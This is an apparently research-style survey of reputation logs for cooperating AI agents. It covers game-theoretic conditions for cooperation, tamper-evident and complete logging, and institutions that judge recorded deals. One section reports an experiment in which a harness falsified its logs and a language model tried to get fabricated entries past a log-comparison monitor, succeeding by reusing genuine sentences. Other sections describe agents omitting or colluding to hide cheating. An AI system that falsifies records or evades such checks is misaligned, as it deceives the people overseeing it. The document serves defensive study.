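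The exception for a large l depends on agents that cooperate with everyone, even known cheats, because one more bad entry would put them in permanent bad standing. They slow the spread of bad entries by not defecting, but cheats exploit them, so their share of the population has to stay below 1/(1 + g), or 40% in the deposit deal. If the loss to a cheated agent in that deal rose from 4 to 8, l would be 4 and cooperation would become possible, because the larger loss makes agents readier to refuse a cheat and accept the bad entry.

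### More permissive results

*Community enforcement when players observe partners' past play* (Takahashi, 2010) reached a much more favourable conclusion. If agents are patient enough, cooperation is an equilibrium in every prisoner's dilemma, even when they see their partner's whole past play but nothing about the partner's partners. *Micro Theory Reading Group* (Celiktemur, 2011), a set of lecture slides on the paper, gives the requirement as δ of at least g/(1 + g) and l/(1 + l). For the donation game both thresholds are one third, which equals c/b, and a record of the last action is enough.

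However, agents are indifferent between cooperating and defecting after every history, which the strictness requirement of Clark and colleagues rules out. *Community enforcement with observation costs* (Awaya, 2014) shows that the result fails if looking up a partner's past has even a tiny cost, because indifferent agents have no reason to look. Software agents face such a cost, since lookups take time and computation. Awaya recovers a folk theorem by letting agents exchange costless messages.

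Takahashi also found strict equilibria, provided g is below l and the log makes no errors. In one strategy, two agents cooperate only if both records are spotless. Celiktemur's slides show that this is a strict equilibrium only when δ lies between g/(1 + g) and l/(1 + l), which is between 1/3 and 1/2 for the joint job. Above the upper limit, agents care so much about their records that they would help a cheat rather than spoil them. In the donation game the two limits coincide, so no value of δ works.

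At δ = 0.95 agents are far too patient for the joint job. Takahashi solves this with Ellison's method of interleaving several games. If agents consult only entries that lie a multiple of 14 rounds back, the next round that counts has weight 0.95¹⁴, or about 0.49, which is inside the range. Any spacing from 14 to 21 rounds works. Clark and colleagues use the same method.

*Observations on Cooperation* (Heller and Mohlin, 2017) models agents who each privately see a few randomly chosen past actions of their partner. A small share of agents follow fixed strategies whatever the payoffs, so past defections help predict what a partner will do. Unless g equals l, the gain from defecting depends on what the partner does, so agents are no longer indifferent as they are in Takahashi's model. Heller and Mohlin find that everyone defects when g exceeds l. When g is below l, cooperation is possible if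 agents see at least two past actions.

The deposit deal therefore passes Heller and Mohlin's test but fails that of Clark and colleagues. Heller and Mohlin allow some indifference, since agents that see exactly one defection do equally well by cooperating or defecting, and some do each. The stricter test seems safer for designers, since owners may program their agents to break ties differently.

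Heller and Mohlin also found that adding context to the record can make cooperation harder to sustain. If agents see both actions in each sampled encounter, cooperation survives only when g is less than (l + 1)/2, which in the donation game means that b must be more than twice c. If agents see only what a partner did to those who cooperated with it, cooperation is possible in every prisoner's dilemma. This record leaves out refusals to cooperate with defectors, so they can't count against anyone. An operator can produce it from a log of both actions, but not from a log of only each agent's own actions.

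### When an agent's own actions are enough

Entries for some dealings need no context, because refusing a deal is a different action from cheating on it. Clark and colleagues add a third action to the prisoner's dilemma, walking away, which leaves both agents worse off than if they had cooperated. First-order records then support cooperation for any payoffs. An agent that meets a known cheat walks away, and readers penalise only agents that accepted a deal and defected. Nobody gains by walking away from an honest partner, so readers don't need to tell justified exits from unjustified ones. A log for such dealings should therefore have separate labels for "declined" and "accepted but did not deliver".

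This does not work where agents ask for favours, such as spare computing time or an answer to a query. In those cases, declining counts as defection, and a reader of the log needs to know who asked.

First-order records are also enough when only one side can cheat. Mastercard's guaranteed settlement covers the buyer's side of a sale, so only the seller can gain by cheating. Buyers can then avoid sellers with bad records at no loss to themselves, and the log needs to record only the sellers' conduct.

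### What a full history adds

When agents act simultaneously in a prisoner's dilemma, a full history cannot sustain more cooperation than second-order records can. But many agents act in turn, as when one pays and the other then delivers, and second-order records have a serious gap in such cases.

When a known cheat meets an agent in good standing, it can visibly cooperate first. If the agent refuses to cooperate in return, it gains 1 but gets a DC entry and loses its standing, which is worth 38. So it cooperates, and the cheat earns 2, the same as an honest agent would. Clark and colleagues note that if agents can move first, strict equilibria with first- or second-order records support only what agents would do in a single encounter. With records that depend on the partner's record, their strategies work for any order of moves. They defend the simultaneous model as a fair approximation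 when cooperation unfolds gradually, but a payment made in one step is not gradual.

If each entry points to the partner's record, a reader of the DC entry can follow the pointer and see that the partner was in bad standing. The pointer must lead to the record as it stood when the two agents interacted. Suppose A helps B on Monday and B cheats for the first time on Tuesday. Under stern judging, a reader who checked only B's current record would wrongly blame A for helping a bad agent.

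Tracing histories backwards is wasteful. If each agent in a population of 101 has 20 entries, the whole log holds only 1,010 encounters, but a reader who goes back two steps follows up to 20 + 400 + 8,000 = 8,420 entries. A program can do less work by reading the log once in order of time and updating each agent's standing as it goes. Language models should probably not do this themselves, because they cooperated slightly less when Tewolde and colleagues showed them more history.

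### The fields of an entry

| Field | What it lets a reader do |
|---|---|
| Both identities | Collect all of an agent's entries and look up its partners |
| Both actions | Tell a refusal of a defector (DD) from cheating (DC), and filter out encounters in which the partner defected |
| Agreed terms and measured outcome | Decide what counts as cooperation in this deal |
| Time of each action | Order the entries, see who moved first, interleave games and give old entries less weight |
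| Pointer to the partner's record at that moment | Work out the partner's standing and apply any assessment rule |

Recording both actions can give agents a reason to lie. Clark and colleagues observe that an agent asked only about its partner's behaviour has no such reason, because its answer doesn't affect its own record. Under a second-order rule the answer does affect it, so a cheat can falsely report that its victim defected and turn its own DC into a harmless DD.

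The terms and outcome matter because real deals seldom divide neatly into cooperation and defection. Clark and colleagues' theorem for second-order records covers games with any finite number of actions. It requires only a punishing action and a target action that gives both agents more than the lowest payoff a partner could hold them to. "Cooperation" can therefore mean whatever two agents agreed to, as long as the entry records the agreement.

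Suppose a seller can deliver any fraction of an order. Delivering 80% costs it 0.8 and is worth 2.4 to the buyer. If the log counts 80% or more as cooperation, selfish agents will deliver exactly 80%, and each will earn 1.6 per encounter instead of 2. If each entry records the fraction delivered, readers can scale the penalty to the shortfall. An offender loses 2.85 in one round of penance but saves only 0.2 by delivering 20% too little, so a 7% chance of penance is enough to deter it. Deterring an agent from delivering nothing takes a 35% chance.

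Lateness needs different treatment because the harm may not grow in proportion to the delay. A temperature reading that arrives an hour late may be as useful as one that arrives on time, or worthless if the lorry has already left. If the log stores the deadline and the delivery time, rather than only "defected", readers who know the trade can judge how much the delay mattered.

Sometimes nobody outside the deal can tell whose fault a failure was. For this case, Heller and Mohlin use a record that shows only whether both agents were satisfied or there was a conflict. Each defection therefore marks both the cheat and its victim. To deter cheating in the donation game, partners must refuse a marked agent with a probability of at least c/b, so each defection leads to at least 2c/b more on average. If b is less than twice c, the refusals multiply until cooperation collapses. With b = 3 and c =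 1, the minimum is two thirds of a defection, and a log that records disputes without showing who was at fault is still enough to sustain cooperation.

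## Making the log tamper-evident and complete

These fields help a reader only if nobody has altered the entries and the log contains the ones that matter. Cryptographers solved the problem of alteration long ago, and the solution adds little overhead. Missing entries are a harder problem, because a hash or a signature can only protect an entry that somebody has written.

### From a hash to a signed checkpoint

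A hash function turns data of any length into a short fingerprint called a hash. All the agent systems described below use SHA-256, which produces a 32-byte hash. The same data always gives the same hash, even the smallest change gives a completely different one, and nobody knows how to find two inputs that share a hash.

In a hash chain, every entry contains the hash of the entry before it. Suppose entry 3 shows that a seller cheated, and the log's operator later rewrites it to show cooperation. Entry 3 then has a new hash, which doesn't match the one stored in entry 4. The operator can update entry 4 to match, but this changes entry 4's hash, so the mismatch moves to entry 5, and so on to the end of the log. Anyone who kept a copy of a later hash can detect the change by comparing that copy with the log.

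A hash chain doesn't protect the last entry in a log, because nothing comes after it. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, edited and deleted entries at ten positions in a log of 10,000. A hash chain revealed the change at nine positions but not at the last. Checking a chain is also slow. To confirm that one entry belongs to a log of 80 million, a reader follows the chain from that entry to the newest hash it trusts. For a randomly chosen entry, this takes 40 million steps on average and a download of about 1.3 GB, even if the operator sends only 32 bytes per entry.

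A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing the hashes in pairs until only one is left. With eight entries, and H for the hash function, the operator computes 15 hashes:

| Level | Hashes |
|---|---|
| Entries | h1, h2, h3, h4, h5, h6, h7, h8 |
| Pairs | h12 = H(h1, h2), h34 = H(h3, h4), h56 = H(h5, h6), h78 = H(h7, h8) |
| Fours | h1234 = H(h12, h34), h5678 = H(h56, h78) |
| Root | H(h1234, h5678) |

Changing any entry changes the root. The operator signs a checkpoint containing the root and the number of entries, and so cannot later deny having vouched for that version of the log.

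An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the log. For entry 3, the operator sends h4, h12 and h5678. The reader hashes entry 3 to get h3, then combines it with h4 to get h34, with h12 to get h1234, and with h5678 to get the root. If this root matches the one in the signed checkpoint, entry 3 is in the log exactly as the reader saw it.

A consistency proof shows that a newer log extends an older one without changing it. Suppose a reader kept the checkpoint from when the log had six entries and its root was H(h1234, h56). The log now has eight entries, and the operator sends h1234, h56 and h78. The reader checks that H(h1234, h56) matches the old root and that H(h1234, H(h56, h78)) matches the new one. Since both roots are computed from the same h1234 and h56, the first six entries have not changed.

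Each doubling of the log adds one hash to an inclusion proof. A log of 80 million entries has between 2²⁶ and 2²⁷ entries, so a proof needs at most 27 hashes, or 864 bytes. A buyer could verify a seller's 20 entries with about 17 KB of proofs. In *Right to History*, Zhang (2026) measured 14 hashes, or 448 bytes, at 10,000 entries. Zhang also cites 3 KB for 80 million entries from Crosby and Wallach's *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, where the proofs presumably carried more than the hashes. Even 3 KB is a tiny fraction of what a chain requires.

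Crosby and Wallach note in their slides that these proofs protect only the entries logged before the operator turned dishonest. An operator that is already dishonest when an entry arrives can log it incorrectly.

### Keeping the log the same for every reader

A dishonest operator can also show different logs to different people, which engineers call a split view. Suppose a seller cheats a buyer and bribes the operator to hide it. The operator builds one tree with the bad entry and another without it, and signs checkpoints for both. It shows the first to the victim and the second to new buyers, and can answer every request for a proof.

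Readers can detect a split view by comparing checkpoints. *Transparency Logs via Append-Only Authenticated Dictionaries* (Tomescu et al., 2019) explains that a single comparison is enough because the two versions never agree again after a fork. Two agents about to make a deal could therefore swap their latest checkpoints and ask the operator for a consistency proof between them. This exposes a fork only if the agents were shown different versions, and a careful operator would try to show the same version to agents that talk to each other.

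Witnesses make the comparison routine. A witness is an independent party that remembers the last checkpoint it signed and signs a new one only after checking a consistency proof. If readers accept a checkpoint only with signatures from at least four of five known witnesses, an operator with two versions needs eight signatures, so at least three witnesses must sign both. Honest witnesses never do this, so the operator needs three dishonest ones. If readers accepted three signatures out of five, one dishonest witness would be enough. In general, with n witnesses and a threshold of k, the operator must corrupt at least 2k − n. A high threshold also makes the log more likely to stall, since with four of five it stalls whenever two witnesses are offline.

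A blockchain can do a similar job. Bindschaedler and colleagues publish the root of every 100 events on one, where all readers see the same value. When they forked a log at ten different points, the full system detected all ten forks, and no version without this step detected any. They estimate that publishing the roots costs $2.30 per 100,000 events on a cheap secondary chain that settles on Ethereum, but $6,885 on Ethereum itself, or about 7 cents per event. That is more than the price of many purchases the log would cover.

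The precedent for all this is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that tell a browser which encryption key belongs to which website. A certificate authority that issued a false certificate could let an impostor pose as a bank. The current standard is *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, published by the IETF, the body that sets most internet standards. According to *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026), the designers of Certificate Transparency recognised the danger of split views but left the method of comparing checkpoints for later work, and other researchers contributed the idea of cosigning witnesses.

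Certificate Transparency also addresses missing entries. Browsers such as Chrome reject certificates that arrive without evidence of logging, so an authority has to log any certificate it wants people to use. An agent that cheats has no comparable reason to log its cheating.

A log's operator may give incomplete answers even when the entries and witnesses are honest. Figuera (2026) notes in *Notarized Agents* that an operator can return ten of twenty matching entries and pass every check on those ten. Inclusion proofs show that an entry is in the log, but they don't show whether there are others. Figuera lists three remedies: the operator signs a statement that its answer is complete, the reader downloads and searches the whole log, or agents submit each entry to several independent logs and readers query all of them. At 512 bytes per entry, a log of 80 million entries is a download of about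 41 GB, which a specialist firm could do once on behalf of many agents.

### Why integrity does not imply completeness

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that signatures and hash chains cannot show that a log is complete. In Zhao's model, an audited party writes its own entries and may leave some out, but never invents any. Independent writers, such as a company's mail gateway, accurately log whatever passes through them. A rule for reading logs is sound if it never confirms a false claim or rejects a true one.

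A signed and chained log cannot prove that a seller delivered on every deal, because the seller may have left a deal out. Suppose the log records 20 deliveries. It would be identical whether those were the seller's only deals or the seller also cheated a twenty-first customer and logged nothing. A rule that uses only the log must give the same verdict in both cases. Confirming the claim would be wrong if the seller cheated, and rejecting it would be wrong if the seller didn't, so a sound rule can only return "undecidable". Checkpoints held by an outside party don't help, because the missing deal would not have changed any of them.

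One authentic entry showing an undelivered order refutes the claim that a seller delivered every order, even if other entries are missing. When sellers write the log themselves, a record with no such entries is almost no evidence for that claim, because they could have left the failures out.

Zhao illustrates the problem with an invented case. A firm's agent keeps a signed log of its external emails with attachments, and the log passes every check. The log lists three emails, but the mail gateway shows four. The agent may have sent the extra email outside its logged path, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. The auditor knows to investigate only because the gateway kept a separate record.

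Missing entries do little harm to cooperation if they go missing at random. With the usual numbers, a cheat gains 1 from cheating and loses 38 from permanent refusal, so the log needs to capture only one act of cheating in 38, or 2.6%, to deter it. With a single round of penance, the log needs to capture 35%. But when agents write their own log entries, a cheat leaves out the ones that would hurt it, so the capture rate for cheating is zero even if the log holds 99% of all deals.

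### The omission experiment

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested what a self-kept hash chain detects in practice. A harness is the program that passes messages between a language model and its tools, and it usually writes the log of what happened. The researchers added a hash chain to the log of aider, a coding harness, and then made aider falsify the log as it ran. In 14 runs aider left the model's reply out of the log, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never produced. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs, as expected, since aider computed the hashes after falsifying the entries.

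Dai and colleagues also kept a log outside the harness. A harness has to call the model and act on its environment, so they put a separate program at each of these points. One stored every request to the model and every reply, and the other stored every process the harness started and every file it changed. They then compared this outside log with the harness's own, counting events missing from the harness's log as omissions and events found only there as inventions. The comparison exposed all 28 falsehoods.

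The test was easy because the researchers knew what they had falsified. In a harder one, they fixed the rules for the comparison in advance and ran three harnesses with a model from another company. The comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations, and the check for inventions raised no false alarms on 84 untouched logs. In an earlier test, the check flagged 37 of 115 untouched logs when it used only the exceptions the researchers had named beforehand. It flagged one after they added more exceptions, some of them written after they had read the logs.

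They also gave a language model the rules and asked it to get fabrications past the check. It failed in all 65 attempts that used newly written text but succeeded in all 35 that reused a genuine sentence from the same log. A stricter rule, which let each genuine sentence count only once, caught all 50 attempts in the next round.

A log can omit events even when no one is being dishonest. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, rejects certain replies from the model, such as those that request several tool calls at once, and logs neither the reply nor the rejection. This happened in 19 of 28 runs with one model. Reading such a log more carefully doesn't help. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 5 whether aider's logs were faithful, it objected to 7 of the 14 logs that were missing a reply, but also to 5 of 13 faithful ones.

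The experiment assumes that whoever runs the outside log is honest. This is reasonable for a company checking its own software, but a buyer dealing with a stranger's agent has no such assurance, because the stranger could run both logs. Dai and colleagues found one record that an operator can't alter, which is the model provider's own copy of every call. All 708 copies matched the outside log exactly. But a buyer would need the provider's help to see them, and they show what the model wrote, which may have little to do with what the seller delivered.

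### Who may write an entry

A shared log for strangers therefore needs entries from someone other than the agent they describe. The main options are these:

| Writer | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The agent alone | Later changes to its entries | Omissions and inventions by the agent or its owner |
| The counterpart alone | The agent hiding or denying a deal | False reports, and counterparts that don't bother to report |
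| Both, with two signatures required | Inventions by either party acting alone | A cheat that refuses to sign |
| A gateway that every action must pass | Silence by either party or both | Actions that bypass the gateway, and a dishonest gateway |

*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) describes log entries made on the agent's own side. The software that runs the agent signs a receipt for each tool call with a key that the language model can't access, so the model cannot forge a receipt for a call that never happened. This protects the owner from a model that makes things up, but it doesn't help a stranger who distrusts the owner, because the owner controls the key.

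Figuera's system, Sello, moves the signature to the service that the agent calls. The service signs a receipt that contains hashes of the request and of its own response, encrypts it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publishes it in a witnessed log. Neither the agent nor its operator can forge a receipt without the service's key. Backdating receipts doesn't help a thief who steals that key, because Sello goes by the time the log accepted them. Creating a receipt takes about 0.45 milliseconds and 467 bytes.

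Figuera designed Sello for owners who want to check their own agents. To use it for indirect reciprocity, owners would have to show their receipts to strangers, and they could show only the flattering ones. Figuera acknowledges that no service issues the receipts yet and that services have little reason to start. Receipts also cannot settle every dispute. In the example of the temperature readings, the seller's signature would prove which readings it sent but not whether it invented them, which the buyer might discover.

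If an entry needs both agents' signatures, an agent that cheats can block the entry that would expose it. Ethereum's draft standard has this weakness, since clients need an agent's permission to leave feedback. A designer can avoid the problem by splitting the entry in two. Both agents sign the terms before anyone pays, when each still wants the deal, and afterwards either one can post the outcome alone. A deal with signed terms and no outcome is then visibly incomplete.

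Signatures cannot expose two agents that agree to log nothing. Two agents have a motive to do this if one of them is a known cheat, since under the usual rules both would defect and earn 0, while cooperating in secret would earn each of them 2. But a secret deal doesn't affect anyone's standing, so each agent can cheat the other without consequences unless they expect to meet again. In the earlier example with 101 agents, partners meet again too rarely for that to deter cheating. Secret trade with known cheats would therefore collapse if partners meet at random. It could survive among agents that choose their partners and return to them, and it would then weaken the punishment that the log is supposed to support.

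A payment for silence is harder to rule out. A cheat saves 1 but would lose 38 if its victim posted the outcome, so it would pay the victim not to post. The victim gains nothing from posting, so it may accept a small payment, and cheating is still profitable if that payment is less than 1.

A gateway logs deals whether or not the parties want it to. For example, a payment network records every payment it processes, so two agents that pay through it can't hide that they traded. Zhao recommends naming a second writer like this for every kind of consequential action and routinely comparing its log with the agent's. This works only if agents can't bypass the gateway, and the log covers only what passes through it. A payment network's log would show that the buyer paid for temperature readings, but not whether anyone had measured the temperature.

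### Logging systems for agents in 2026

Several research groups built logging systems for agents in 2026. Their measurements suggest that speed and storage are not serious obstacles, although the figures are not directly comparable.

| System | Who writes | Added time | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Flight Recorder | Software in the operator's tool gateway | 48 microseconds per event (median) | 512 bytes per event |
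| Right to History | A trusted program on the owner's computer | 0.7 to 1.3 milliseconds per action (median) | 448 bytes per inclusion proof at 10,000 entries |
| NovaFabric | Capture software on the operator's side | Too small to separate from noise | 76 KB per run |

Agent Flight Recorder logs each action together with the policy check, any human approval, the effects, and the identity of any agent that delegated the task. This takes 512 bytes per event, nearly double the 272 bytes of plain logging. At 512 bytes each, a million deals a day would take less than 200 GB a year. The structured fields also make the log easier to search. In one test, a text search for safety checks returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant, while a search on the structured fields returned just the relevant one. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that completeness is not a goal of their system, because the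 recorder misses any action that bypasses the gateway. They suggest running the gateway on hardware that can prove which program it is running, so that outsiders could check that nobody has replaced the gateway's program.

Zhang's Right to History system puts a small trusted program, called a kernel, between the agents and the log. It can process about 400 actions a second. Zhang proves that the kernel logs every action it receives and permits, as long as the agent has enough of its resource budget left. However, the agent carries out the action elsewhere and then reports it, and the kernel doesn't check that the report is true. Zhang compares this with Certificate Transparency, which shows that an authority claims to have issued a certificate, but not that the certificate's contents are correct. The kernel also doesn't defend against someone with full control of the computer, so it protects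 owners from their agents but gives strangers little protection from the owners.

Seyedkazemi Ardebili's NovaFabric packages everything a system captures about a run into one signed file. Across 100 paired runs, the median run was 1.8% faster with capture on, which only shows that the overhead is smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. NovaFabric rejected all three kinds of tampering Seyedkazemi Ardebili tried.

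NovaFabric also had trouble keeping complete records. A programming error in an early build disconnected the hooks from the recorder, so it lost network calls, file changes and human approvals while everything appeared to work. After repairs, the files contained on average 65% of the kinds of evidence that each test scenario called for, and most of the rest were kinds that NovaFabric cannot yet capture. In a separate large test, a server reported success for 41,774 uploads without writing any rows to its database. Seyedkazemi Ardebili found the lost events only by comparing each file with a list of what it should have contained. A shared log also needs such a list, and signed terms for every deal would provide one.

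### What Article 12 requires

Article 12 of the EU AI Act will soon require high-risk AI systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs) over ...". Zhang notes that Article 19 sets a minimum retention period of six months.

The duty was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, the date Zhang's February paper still gives, but an amending regulation of July 2026 postponed it. As Zhao reports, it now applies from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products in Annex I, such as machinery and medical devices. An agent that buys freight space would probably fall under neither annex.

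Article 12 leaves the technical method open. Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that it doesn't require cryptographic protection against tampering. Zhao adds that it doesn't specify which entries would settle a particular claim, or who should write them. A company could therefore comply by keeping an ordinary log of its own system and never showing it to the other agents it deals with.

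## Deciding who judges the recorded actions

A witnessed log shows what happened but not how to judge it, and one disagreement over a verdict can lead to many more. Suppose B cheats an honest agent, and A, which helps everyone, later helps B. Under simple standing, A is good, because that rule never penalises an agent for helping. Under stern judging, A is bad, because an agent is good only if it helps good partners and refuses bad ones.

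Now let X follow simple standing and Y follow stern judging, and let each act on its own verdicts:

| Entry | Verdict under simple standing | Verdict under stern judging |
|---|---|---|
| B cheats an honest agent | B is bad | B is bad |
| A helps B | A is good | A is bad |
| X helps A | X is good | X is bad |
| Y refuses A | Y is bad | Y is good |
| X refuses Y | X is good | X is bad |
| Y refuses X | Y is bad | Y is good |

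X and Y have applied their rules without a single mistake, and they now refuse each other.

The dispute also spreads to agents that had nothing to do with B. Suppose half of a large population uses each rule and an agent's latest action as a donor sets its standing. A disputed agent meets one donor on average before it next acts as a donor itself. If only simple-standing readers approve of the agent, as with A, a simple-standing donor helps it and becomes disputed like A, while a stern donor refuses it and becomes disputed like Y. If only stern readers approve of the agent, as with Y, a simple-standing donor refuses it and becomes disputed like A, while a stern donor helps it and keeps the approval of all readers. Let u be the expected number of disputes that a case like A's causes, counting itself, and v the number for a case like Y's. Then u = 1 + u/2 + v/2 and v = 1 + u/2, which gives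 u = 6 and v = 4. A's one act of help therefore leads to five more disputed agents on average before the spread ends, and the same happens each time A helps a known cheat.

Agents that send each other verdicts instead of log entries still need to agree on what the verdicts mean. When Zhu and colleagues limited language-model agents to rating each other 1 or 0, cooperation dropped sharply unless the agents shared a convention for what the numbers meant. Even with a convention, several models cooperated less than when they could gossip in ordinary sentences.

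### When every agent keeps its own opinions

Agents can disagree about who is good even if they all use the same rule. Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*, studied private assessment, in which each agent keeps its own list of who is good. Earlier work on the leading eight had assumed public assessment, in which everyone accepts a single standing for each agent. In the private model, a random donor meets a random recipient each round. Every other agent has some probability of seeing what the donor did, and sometimes mistakes help for refusal or the reverse. Most of the leading eight were no longer stable under these conditions.

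*Evolution of cooperation via (in)direct reciprocity under imperfect information* (Schmid, 2021) describes simulations of 90 agents. A third followed one of the rules, a third always helped and a third always defected. Agents saw 90% of interactions and misread 5% of those. The table gives the share of verdicts that were "good" after two million interactions. For comparison, the last two columns apply the equations in *Convergence of reputations under indirect reciprocity* (Morsky, Plotkin and Akçay, 2024) to the same mix of agents, with one public verdict on each agent and a 5% error rate. Staying, another of the leading eight, leaves a donor's standing unchanged when the donor meets a bad agent.

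| Rule | Rule-followers, private | Permanent cheats, private | Rule-followers, public | Permanent cheats, public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple standing | 90% | 31% | 95% | 29% |
| Stern judging | 50% | 50% | 95% | 37% |
| Staying | 86% | 5% | 95% | 5% |

Under private stern judging, the verdicts contain no information at all. A public verdict repairs that, but it still clears more than a third of the cheats. The reason is that a cheat earns a good standing by refusing another cheat, which happens often when a third of the population cheats. Staying gives no credit for such refusals. (Its private figures do depend on the opinions that agents start with.)

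Schmid also let agents copy whichever strategy earned more, with b set to five times c. Permanent defection took over for four of the eight rules, including simple standing and stern judging. The staying rule held only a moderate share of the population.

Fujimoto and Ohtsuki (2022), in *Reputation structure in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment*, give equations that explain why stern judging does so badly. Suppose a share p of readers regard a recipient as good. If the donor helps, only those readers approve, so the share who regard the donor as good is also p. If the donor refuses, the other readers approve, and the share is 1 − p. Now let each reader independently reverse its verdict with probability e. After the donor helps, the share who approve is e + (1 − 2e)p, and its distance from one half is 1 − 2e times that of p. The distance shrinks by the same factor after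 a refusal.

With e at 2%, a unanimous verdict on one agent becomes a 98 to 2 split on the next donor in the chain. After ten links the split is 83 to 17, and after fifty it is 56 to 44. Eventually half the readers approve of any agent, whatever it has done. Cheats then receive as much help as honest agents without giving any, so everyone ends up defecting.

Under simple standing, by contrast, an agent that helps gets 98% approval whatever readers thought of the recipient, so doubts about the recipient don't carry over to the helper. *The evolution of moral rules in a model of indirect reciprocity* (2021) finds that private assessment works only with rules that let a good agent help a bad one without losing its standing, which only four of the leading eight rules do.

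A shared log would remove much of the noise in these models. Every reader would see all the recorded interactions, and any wrong entry would be the same for everyone. If all readers ran the same program on the same entries, they would always reach the same verdict, and stern judging would be safe from this kind of collapse. They would also need to agree on a checkpoint, since one additional entry can reverse a verdict. If each reader instead asks a language model to interpret the entries, the independent errors come back.

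### Bringing separate opinions together

Agents that judge separately could share their opinions. *Making public reputation out of private assessments* (Mun, Le and Baek, 2024) models opinions as numbers between 0 and 1, which agents average with one another until they agree. Cooperation withstands errors under only four of the leading eight rules, again those that let a good agent help a bad one. Under stern judging, all agents end up with a standing of exactly one half, so averaging removes the disagreement but doesn't recover the lost information about who behaved well. Even under the four rules that withstand errors, slightly different rules can drift into the population because nothing selects against them.

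A finer scale works better for some rules. In *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* (2023), each reader keeps a numerical score for every agent and judges the agent good if the score is above a threshold, so one misreading seldom changes the judgment. Staying and two other rules then made up more than 80% of the simulated population, but simple standing and stern judging still lost to defection.

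Agents are slow to reach agreement through gossip. Suppose one randomly chosen agent at a time copies another's opinion of some third agent. In a population of 100, each copy removes about one part in 4,950 of the remaining disagreement. Removing 95% of it takes about 14,800 copies, or roughly 150 per agent, and the surviving opinion is just one that some agent started with. By comparison, each agent can look up a broadcast verdict in one step.

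Readers can also judge a donor by the donor's own view of the recipient, which biologists call empathetic assessment. An agent that refused to help an honest partner it had misjudged would then keep its good standing. A log could support this by storing the donor's verdict on the recipient in the entry. However, Radzvilavicius, Kessinger and Plotkin (2021) point out in *Adherence to public institutions that foster cooperation* that a donor could avoid the cost of helping by pretending to think badly of everybody. Entries would therefore have to cite the evidence for the verdict.

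### One institution, one verdict

Radzvilavicius, Kessinger and Plotkin propose an institution of Q judges that announces one verdict on each agent. It announces "good" only if enough judges approve to meet a threshold q. In a strict institution all of them must approve, and in a tolerant one a single approval is enough. The researchers simulated 50 agents with b = 5, c = 1 and 2% rates of both failed help and mistaken judgment. Under each of the norms they tested (scoring, shunning, simple standing and stern judging), some institution produced high cooperation. The best institution always had more than one judge, though two were usually enough.

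The right threshold depends on the rule. The table below shows the share of rule-followers announced as good, then the chance that a lone permanent cheat is announced as good. These figures use the same error rates and assume that each judge looks at a different, randomly chosen deal.

| Rule | One judge | Two judges, strict | Two judges, tolerant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stern judging | 96.2% / 5.7% | 92.6% / 0.8% | 99.8% / 4.2% |
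| Shunning | 33.8% / 2.0% | 0.04% / 0.04% | 99.8% / 4.0% |

Under shunning, bad standing spreads, so mistakes multiply until hardly anyone is in good standing. A second, tolerant judge stops this, because an honest agent then needs only one of its two sampled deals to be with a good partner. If both judges read the same entry, the share of good standings rises only to 67%. Mistakes don't multiply this way under stern judging, where a strict institution is better because it clears fewer cheats.

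Agents must also be willing to follow the institution. To test this, Radzvilavicius and colleagues introduced a single follower into a population of private judges and measured how often following spread to everyone. Under stern judging, it spread more often than chance if the institution was strict, but not if it was tolerant. While few agents follow a strict institution, it declares most agents bad, so the first follower helps almost nobody and gives up almost nothing. Half the population disapproves of it, the same share as if it judged privately. A follower of a tolerant institution helps nearly everyone and gets half as much help back. Once everyone follows, a lone private judge does worse than the followers, because it sometimes refuses to help agents that all the others consider good and loses its good standing.

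### Paying, auditing and bribing the judges

Kessinger and Plotkin (2024), in *Institutions of public judgment established by social contract and taxation*, work out who would pay for such an institution. They assume stern judging and, in the simplest case, one judge that errs with probability u. If everyone follows the institution, an honest agent is in good standing with probability 1 − u, and a cheat with probability 2u(1 − u). Honest agents do better than cheats if b/c, the ratio of cooperation's benefit to its cost, is above 1/(1 − 2u). With b = 3 and c = 1, this holds as long as the judge is wrong less than a third of the time. But everyone acts on the judge's mistakes, so at u = 2%, one honest agent in fifty is refused by all its partners until the next verdict.

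Without the institution, everybody defects and earns nothing, so agents would rationally pay up to their gain from cooperation, which is 2 × 0.98 = 1.96 per round. In Kessinger and Plotkin's model, the institution charges every agent a compulsory fee equal to a share r of this maximum. At r = 10%, each of 101 agents pays about 0.2 per round, and the judges split the total of 19.8.

If an audit catches an agent dodging the fee, the agent gets a bad standing and its partners then refuse to cooperate with it. Honest agents have no reason to dodge if the chance of an audit in each round is greater than the fee rate r, so a 10% fee requires audits in slightly more than 10% of rounds.

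Bribery is harder to prevent. A judge caught taking a bribe loses its salary, so the smallest bribe it will accept is its salary times β, the chance of getting caught in that round. An honest agent earns 1.76 per round after the 10% fee. An agent that cheats every round and bribes judges to keep its good standing earns 3 per round minus the bribes. To make this unprofitable, the bribes must total at least 1.24 per round, which requires β to be at least 6.2%. Adding judges doesn't change this threshold, because they share the same budget and each accepts a proportionally smaller bribe.

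Raising the fee to 30% makes the judges' salaries worth protecting and lowers the required β to 2.7%, but it leaves honest agents with only 1.37 per round. With 10,001 agents, the 10% fee would need a β of only 0.06%, because many more agents fund the same salaries. Higher fees can backfire against cheats that bribe only after an audit catches them dodging, because if audits of both agents and judges are rare, these cheats hardly ever pay, while honest agents always do.

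These sums assume that a bribed verdict is hard to spot. If the entries are public and the rule is a public program, any reader can rerun it and catch a false verdict immediately, so β is close to 1. Bribery remains a serious risk where the judge has to decide something that a program can't, such as whether a seller invented its temperature readings.

### Language models as judges

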